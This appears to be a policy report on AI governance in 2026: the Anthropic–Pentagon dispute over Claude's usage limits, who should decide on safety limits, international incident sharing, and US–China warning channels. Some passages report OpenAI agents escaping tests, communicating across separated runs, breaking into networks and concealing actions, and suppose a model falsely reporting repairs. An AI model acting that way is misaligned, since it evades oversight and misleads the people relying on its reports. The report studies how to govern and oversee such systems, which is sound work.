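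Legislation is possible but far from certain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day. Stanton expects the prospects to change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law would need substantial Republican support.

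## When a government and an AI company disagree over safety limits

Governments buy AI models as well as regulate them, and a government that relies on a model may want to keep using it when the developer wants to shut it down. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two contractual limits on how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all defence business. The dispute did not happen during an AI emergency, but it is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government and its AI supplier each claim final authority over safety limits.

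### What each side demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its usual terms and allowed offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system kills without a person making the decision.

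In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), so the argument was mostly about who decides. The department did have a practical worry, since a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a software company's approval. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company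 in real time to request an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

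### The powers the government used

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. President Trump announced the first penalty more than an hour before the deadline.

| Power | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits | Not used |
| Presidential directive, 27 February | Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful, according to the California court |
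| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from national security systems | Set aside by the California court on 27 August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | Upheld by the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September |

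These measures were not very consistent. Using the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, but days later the department called Anthropic a threat to national security. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

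### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington sole authority over challenges under the 2018 law. In California, Judge Rita Lin examined the department's claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is on a military system. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks the model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's remaining reason was its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public, and Lin ruled that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

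The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 law's broader definition of supply chain risk as requiring no bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that Anthropic could be a risk even without an off switch, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot use an old version forever. The court also accepted that urgency could justify excluding the company before hearing its objections, whereas Lin had found no urgency. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits.

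The majority was right that a developer can change a model's behaviour through the next version, but that is true of every developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao's remark at the May hearing that "this is a fundamental black box", which also applies to every developer. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic says in its rehearing request, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

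Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Lin's ruling against the other measures also stands, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) noted in September.

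Anthropic might not regain the contract even if it wins the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, points out that Lin's ruling does not require the department to use Claude, and that Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete. The National Security Agency and NASA, however, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

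### What other developers accepted

In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so other developers faced the same demand. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by running the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and involving its security-cleared staff. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier, and Google reportedly did so in April. Google's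 contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

OpenAI's written limits resemble the ones that got Anthropic excluded, but OpenAI's published wording on weapons relied on existing law and department policy, which the government can change. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply after such a change. OpenAI may still have more control in practice, since a company that runs the model in its own cloud can adjust or stop it, and Anthropic could do neither.

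### Three views of who should decide

The case for elected government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says in a statement from the institute that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An army that plans around a tool also has to know that it will work, which is impossible if the supplier might withhold it on moral grounds.

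But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful in a classified programme, and courts may never see it. The defence department can also rewrite some of the rules itself. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says a June 2026 memorandum told the defence secretary to issue a new directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the same memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

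The developer's claim to decide is strongest when the dispute is about whether the model works. Anthropic trained Claude and knows how it fails, and a manufacturer has good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it thinks the product will kill the wrong people. Refusing also leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere, as the department did. The developer's claim is weaker when there are fewer suppliers, because a refusal by the only company with a capable enough model is effectively a veto. The claim is also weaker when the dispute is about surveillance. Whether a state should be able to monitor its citizens on a large scale is mainly a political question, and knowing how to train a model gives a company no special authority to answer it.

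An independent oversight body would have no commercial or military stake in the dispute. The best argument for one is how long this case took. Michael wrote on 2 March that Claude might contain "backdoors", and a court took until 27 August to find that Anthropic had no such access. An inspector with a security clearance and some engineers could probably have found that out in days. The inspector could also have tested whether Claude was reliable enough for the disputed uses. However, such a body would lack the legitimacy to decide what a country may do in a war, and neither the EU's AI Office nor the American AI institute has this oversight role.

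### If the government wants the model kept running

Suppose hackers are attacking a country's power grid, and the country's armed forces are using an AI model to find and repair the damage. The developer's own tests show that this version of the model sometimes reports repairs it has not made. The developer wants the model withdrawn immediately, but the government refuses.

If elected officials decide, the model stays on. They may be right, since they know how bad the attack is and what would happen without the model, but they may not understand the defect. This is more or less American policy already. The June memorandum, which Just Security quotes, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The developer could therefore propose a fix but not impose one. The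 Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* identifies contract termination as the backstop, which would be little use in the middle of an attack. The memorandum's other precaution, buying from several rival companies, is better because a military with a second model ready can take a warning about the first one seriously.

Letting the developer decide might change nothing, because a company in Anthropic's position could not access the copy on the military's computers. It could only refuse to supply the next version. If the model ran in the company's own cloud, the developer could cut it off, and several cities might lose power. A company should not be able to do that alone, even when it is right about the defect.

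An oversight body could order something in between, such as keeping the model on while engineers check each repair by hand and the military prepares a replacement. This would be the best of the three results, but it depends on people who already have clearances and know the system. Anthropic's vetting for a top-secret facility clearance took 18 months.

The developer should have a duty to warn the government and the oversight body immediately, with its evidence, and should remain free to refuse to provide further versions. Elected officials should hear from the specialists and then decide whether to keep running the model already in use.

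### If the government wants the model withdrawn

A government may believe a model is dangerous while the model's developer says the risk is small and wants to keep selling it. This is roughly what happened with the June export order against Anthropic.

That order worked quickly, but it came from a government that had been fighting the company since February and did not share its evidence. Just Security, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the letter followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Jassy's concerns may have been sound, but a warning from a business partner and competitor needs independent checking before a government shuts down a product because of it.

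The developer is a poor final judge of safety limits because it earns money from the model and other people would bear much of the harm. Anthropic argued for more caution than the government in February and for less in June. Both positions could have been correct, but each time the company trusted its own assessment of its model, and a less careful company would do the same.

An oversight body would be most useful in this situation, because the disagreement is mainly technical. The government could suspend the model immediately, give the body a few days to reproduce the alleged flaw, and lift the suspension if it found nothing serious. Customers who depend on the model would lose access during the suspension. Allied governments, for example, were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security points out that Washington made Anthropic cut off their access, which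 the June memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States.

A rule that always favours one side, whether the government or the company, gives a bad result in one of these emergencies. The best approach here is the same compromise that suits declaring an emergency, in which the oversight body judges the danger and elected officials decide what to do. Companies would keep the right to set terms before a sale. Limits on surveillance should be set by law, so that they do not depend on which supplier wins the contract.

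### An oversight body that depends on the government

That arrangement assumes the body can tell a government something it does not want to hear. Events after Trump's directive of 27 February give reason to doubt this. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. The Securities and Exchange Commission had staff remove it from its systems. Congress set up both as independent agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also records that the Energy Department's nuclear security arm told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, though it is not clear whether the pause covered its tests of those models for nuclear risks.

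This shows how quickly a president's public statement can become policy across the government, even in parts meant to be insulated from it. It does not prove that a regulator would falsify its conclusions under pressure, because dropping a supplier is easier than suppressing a safety finding. But an American AI institute funded from the same budget would have good reason to expect trouble if it declared Claude safe in March, or if it declared a favoured company's model unsafe at any time. The removal of Collin Burns in April also suggests this risk.

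Financial dependence is probably the easiest kind to reduce. A legislature can fund the body several years ahead, or charge developers a fee set in law, so that no minister can cut the budget after an awkward report. Protecting the director from dismissal helps less than it might seem. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

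Classified uses are harder to inspect. The body could judge a military model only if the military let it see how the model was being used, and the developer could not supply that information, since Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. A government could keep an inspector out by delaying a clearance. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the June memorandum dropped the layered reviews that its predecessor required before deployment, so there may be fewer internal documents for an inspector to read. The law should give the body a fixed number of staff with standing clearances and let it report to a legislative committee that can receive secrets. If the military refuses access, the body should tell the committee and decline to give an opinion, because an assessment based on selected documents could be worse than none.

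Enforcement is the hardest part, because the body would need the government's help to enforce an order against the government. Courts can step in, but they are slow and somewhat reluctant. Anthropic filed its case in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and got a ruling 200 days later. In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. A safety body would have a stronger claim to urgency than a company losing revenue, but judges would still hesitate to overrule a defence secretary in wartime.

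The body's most dependable power would therefore be to put its assessment on record with people the executive does not control. It could send the legislature a written finding within hours of a dispute, and the government would have to respond in writing if it kept the model running despite the finding. This would not stop a determined president, but officials would know that the legislature had a copy of any warning they ignored.

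## Sharing information among AI institutes and UN bodies

When an AI institute learns something about a dangerous model, other governments need to know too, because the same model may be running in their hospitals or attacking their networks. No treaty requires governments to share such findings, and no international body has the job of bringing governments together to act on them.

### How findings would travel today

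In the first days of an emergency, foreign governments would mainly want to know:

- how to recognise the system, for example by the accounts and network addresses it uses
- which weakness let it get in or get out
- what it can do, according to tests
- what has stopped it elsewhere

Signs of an attack and ways to stop it are the most urgent information and the easiest to share. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, can block a network address without learning anything about how a company built its model. Test results are more sensitive because a detailed account of what a model can do may help someone misuse it.

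If an American developer discovered that one of its models was breaking into foreign networks, it would probably tell the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a voluntary agreement. Officials there would ask the White House and the intelligence agencies what they could share, then perhaps call the UK AI Security Institute, with which they have jointly tested models. The company might report separately to the EU's AI Office. Most other governments would find out from the news or from victims in their own countries.

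In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were continuing. Other governments with similar benefit systems would want Britain to share what it knew about which tools the attackers used and how they got in, even before investigators were certain.

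### The bodies that already exist

| Body | Who belongs to it | Main work | Role in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing AI | No formal role; members could compare findings |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Reports on non-military AI | Can assess an incident from evidence others provide |
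| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | Discussion of national approaches | None |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | UN staff | Supporting the panel and other UN work on technology | None yet, though it could write procedures |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries | Definitions and incident data | None |

The network of institutes comes closest to having the right people. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST, the American standards agency, listed information sharing among the network's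 priorities at the time. The members changed the name in December 2025. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that they had also recommitted themselves to the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

That work would help in an emergency because institutes that test models the same way can compare results quickly. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good testing practice. But membership does not oblige an institute to warn the others. Australia is a member, but that did not entitle it to hear from the American institute about the OpenAI agent that got into its health database.

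The UN bodies include more countries but have less access. The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 and appoints its members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat but cannot direct the panel's scientific work, and the panel does not need UN approval for its findings. This independence would be valuable in a dispute between governments. But the panel's mandate excludes military AI, so the panel might have to stay out of an emergency that began with a military system.

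The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy, and the United Nations says it is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests from which its agents later reached the internet. The next session is due in 2027.

Countries could describe AI incidents using the standard questions the OECD has published, which would help officials tell whether two countries were reporting the same event. The OECD also tracks incidents through news reports, but these are a poor source for an emergency warning because they miss whatever companies and governments keep secret. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that none of the international bodies working on AI, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, yet looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis. They find that the UN lacks the necessary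 speed and technical capacity, and that spending cuts are making this worse.

### The panel's brief on the July incident

On 21 September 2026, the scientific panel published its first thematic brief, on OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. The brief is the best available evidence of how quickly a UN body can assess an AI incident.

| Starting point | Days until the brief |
|---|---|
| 13 July, when the attack ended | 70 |
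| 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible | 62 |
| 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the models | 54 |
| 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report | 26 |

The brief came much too late to help contain the agents. But the last row is the fairest measure of the panel's speed, because little detailed evidence was public before late August. Under international aviation rules, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days of a crash, and they can examine the wreckage. The panel saved some time by publishing an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

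The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that it relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel had no power to demand OpenAI's logs or question its staff, so it would have had little to assess if OpenAI had published nothing.

Within those limits, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that nobody had directed the agents' individual steps, even when they communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate. The immediate lesson it drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control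 is, and it described options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of making recommendations.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. It also criticises the panel's choice of case and its lack of openness about how it works. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the panel did put neglected cybersecurity first. But the disagreement would matter a great deal in an emergency. Governments need to deal with a single company if its carelessness is the cause, but if the cause is a common training method, they need to warn every developer using it, since any of them may have the same problem. A convener should therefore send the evidence along with the diagnosis, so that other institutes can check it.

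The brief also points out that sharing information is useful because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

### What stops institutes from sharing

Some of the evidence will be classified. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group has stolen a model because it has been reading the group's messages, and a warning could reveal that surveillance. Allied agencies also usually follow a rule against passing on a secret without permission from the government that supplied it. A British institute might therefore know of a danger to Kenya and be unable to mention it. Agencies already partly solve this problem by writing a short version that leaves out how they know. This works well for a list of network addresses to block, but less well for an accusation against another country, which few governments will accept without seeing the evidence.

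Trade secrets cause a similar problem with companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that developers treat safety test results, training data and model designs as proprietary. An institute that gets access by agreement could lose it by sharing too much. The EU has a clearer legal route, because its AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that protects it adequately. Governments could sign such arrangements now, before an emergency makes them urgent.

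Companies also worry about how regulators or courts will use their reports. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the business professor Tim Laseter warns that firms may hide weaknesses if reports "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". Firms do sometimes keep incidents quiet. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports one such case, related to the July attack.

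In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this fear for cyberattacks by protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack with the government or one another. The law was close to expiring in November 2026, when a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If the law lapses, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise against sharing. Even if Congress renews it, a finding that a model can help design a pathogen might not count as a sign of a cyberattack.

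The last obstacle is that an institute may lack permission to share information. No statute directs the British and American institutes to warn foreign governments, so in a crisis their staff would wait for ministers or the White House to decide. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists as one of its findings "Response capacity exists on paper only". Institutes have few written arrangements for sharing information with each other. Each government could fix this with a standing instruction that lets its institute share technical warning signs immediately, while ministers keep control of intelligence and detailed test results.

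### What happened when the UN improvised

The UN has created a coordinating body during an emergency before. On 19 September 2014, the General Assembly backed Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's plan for a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, a day after the Security Council passed a resolution on the epidemic. It was the UN's first emergency health mission, and it began 42 days after the WHO declared an international emergency.

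The mission gave the response a single head who reported to the Secretary-General and could press several UN agencies to work to one plan. It brought in vehicles, aircraft and communications equipment, and kept governments' attention on the epidemic. It set simple targets for 1 December, which were to isolate and treat 70% of patients and to bury 70% of the dead safely. Guinea and Liberia largely met them, while Sierra Leone had more trouble. It is hard to say how much the mission contributed to this, since national governments, aid groups and foreign armed forces were also working on the epidemic, and local people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

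The mission's drawbacks came mostly from its having to start from nothing. It had to recruit staff and set up offices while people were dying. Its headquarters was in Accra, Ghana, which had no Ebola cases, so its leaders were a flight away from the three worst-affected countries. It also worked alongside the UN's normal system for coordinating aid instead of using it, which left some aid groups unsure whom to deal with. In 2015 an independent panel reviewing the WHO's performance recommended against setting up a full UN mission in future health emergencies. The mission closed on 31 July that year, after just over ten months.

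A new AI body would be harder to set up. In 2014 the UN could borrow doctors and logistics staff from its own agencies, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies involved. Forty-two days is also a long time in a software emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to being stopped inside Hugging Face in about five days. To convene anyone in an AI emergency, the UN needs to choose the people and write the procedures beforehand.

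### The emergency platform

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed something similar for global shocks in general. His "emergency platform", which he set out in detail in March 2023, would have been a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts, not a permanent organisation. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to start a platform for a limited period when a shock was severe enough. The possible shocks included pandemics and major disruption in cyberspace.

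Some governments feared that the plan would give the Secretary-General too much power or duplicate existing bodies. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states agreed that the world needs a better coordinated response to "complex global shocks" and supported the Secretary-General's role in convening states. But they did not grant the standing authority, and asked only for ideas on strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states.

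The Pact's definition of a shock requires severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. Like China's thresholds for cyber incidents, it would therefore exclude an escaped model that had not yet done much damage. The Secretary-General can still invite governments and companies to a meeting without anyone's permission, but they can decline.

### Ready-made tools and contact points

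Chatham House suggests that states draft agreements in advance and leave them unsigned until a crisis makes governments willing to sign. The drafts would set out the main duties and consist of separate parts, so that governments could use only the parts that suited the event. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as using AI to design biological weapons, would trigger particular procedures. The model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft of the amendment, which covers a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before states agreed on it.

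That example also shows the weakness of the idea, since a finished draft can sit unused for years without political support. The idea should work better for small practical matters, such as an emergency telephone list, than for a treaty limiting what companies may build. Governments rarely object to such a list, and they have little to gain by negotiating one during an attack.

The same paper proposes teams of technical experts who could help with an AI incident in another country, as teams already do for disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. It suggests that the network of AI institutes host them, beginning with allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic because those governments trust one another and several of their institutes have agreements with AI developers. But starting with allies would leave out China and most developing countries, which may need outside experts more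 than the allies do.

National contact points would reach more governments at low cost. Each government would name an office that can be reached at any hour and can alert the right ministry. Every party to the International Health Regulations already has one for disease. In 2024 the UN opened a similar directory for cyber incidents, with both diplomatic and technical contacts, and more than 100 states have joined. Adding an AI specialist to each entry would be quicker than building a second directory. Governments might still fail to use the directory, and they would have to test the numbers regularly.

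### Britain's Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described the prime minister presenting Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November Burnham named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four aims:

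1. People can direct AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Quick reporting is the aim most relevant to an emergency, but the announcement mentions only telling "governments and the public" and does not say whether a government that receives a report must warn others. Britain could settle this in the standards that its AI Security Institute has promised to publish for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help immediately, since a government without its own specialists could ask for the institute's.

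The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Burnham's admission that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He also said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months together. Yet Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it could spend a year asking other countries to impose duties that its own developers do not have.

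Britain has some claim to be a broker, because it persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. But China may still doubt Britain's neutrality, because Britain is a close American ally and coordinates a network that China does not belong to.

### Choosing a convener

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes cooperation on AI as developing through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China for AI incidents, and the UN. An emergency convener could come from any of these three.

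| | UN convener | Small group of states with frontier developers | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, unless states agree procedures in advance | Hours, if the members are on speaking terms | Hours for technical signs; longer if governments must approve each message |
| Legitimacy | Highest, since every country has a voice | Low among countries outside the group | Moderate on technical questions; weak on political ones |
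| Access to evidence | Only what companies and governments volunteer | Best, since the members can compel their own companies | Good where institutes have agreements with developers |
| Likely failure | Members argue over wording while the incident grows | Members protect their own companies | Specialists know the danger but may not tell anyone |

Suppose agents running on an American company's model are spreading through hospital networks in Kenya and Brazil. Kenya could ask its partners in the international network of AI institutes for help, but Brazil is not a member. A small group led by the United States could get the model switched off fastest, because the company is American. But Kenya and Brazil would not be part of that group, and they would have to trust the US government's account of what had happened. At the UN, both countries could speak and ask for help, but nobody there would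 have the company's logs.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended dividing the work between a broad UN process, for legitimacy, and a separate, scientist-led body, for speed and technical depth. That plan concerned scientific reports, and even the faster body would have published only once a year, but the same division could suit an emergency. The network of institutes would write a short technical warning within hours. The UN's technology office would send it to every country's contact point without editing it or waiting for states' approval. Governments with authority over the developer would handle the shutdown, and the Secretary-General would call a wider meeting if the affected countries needed help or disputed the facts.

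The United States may resist even a relay for warnings. At the UN in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But a relay has no power over any company, so it should be easier to accept than a new regulator. The Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) shows that Washington is willing to exchange some warnings even with a rival. Many other governments want the UN involved. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that month, while only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier.

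The relay should also accept warnings from the country under attack, because the target of an attack may notice the danger before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. If only the developer's home country could send warnings and it stayed silent, no one else would be warned.

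## Warning a rival government

When an AI system accidentally breaks into a rival country's networks, the government of the country it came from has to decide whether to admit it. The decision matters most for the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers and prepare for possible war with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a standing channel through which named officials of the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no clear public evidence that it was working.

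### Reasons to warn and reasons to stay silent

The main reason to warn a rival is that it may mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, raised this danger in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An OpenAI model's intrusion into Australia's health database shows how this could happen. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, dates the intrusion to June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, investigators might have traced the intrusion to a company that supplies the Pentagon, and they would have had good reason to suspect espionage. An early message from Washington would have given Beijing another explanation before it chose a response.

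A rival may also be able to help. Copies of a runaway agent could be running on rented servers in its territory, where only the rival can order a shutdown. If a government stays silent and the rival later discovers the incident, the rival is unlikely to believe it was an accident.

But a warning reveals both weakness and capability. The rival learns that a company failed to contain its model, and perhaps how, and could exploit the same flaw before anyone fixes it. The rival also learns that a model can get through a port's defences unaided, which any intelligence service would like to know. If the government learned of the incident by spying on the rival's networks, a warning could expose the spying. The rival could also publish the admission or bring it up in trade talks.

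The government that receives a warning has a different worry, that a state could launch a deliberate attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. A warning cannot prove the sender's innocence, but it is more believable if it contains details the receiver can check in its own records and if the activity stops when the sender said it would.

The case for warning a rival depends largely on whether the rival would notice the event anyway. If an agent has touched only American systems, Washington would reveal a good deal by telling Beijing and gain little. If the agent is inside Chinese networks, Chinese defenders may already have seen it, so a warning reveals less, and the risk that Beijing will misread the event is much higher.

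### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On 16 November that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide a way to verify it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

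Formal talks on AI risks did not resume until 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would establish an AI dialogue, but gave no details of what it would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that he expected talks within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable.

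In May, Xiao and other Chinese scholars called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for this on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that AI was on the agenda. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

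Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump said he wanted to leave AI, which he calls "super intelligence", "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two countries later agreed on a channel for warnings, which is consistent with Trump's statement because such a channel does not limit what either country can build.

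The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both cover AI only briefly, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages.

| | American text | Chinese text |
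|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
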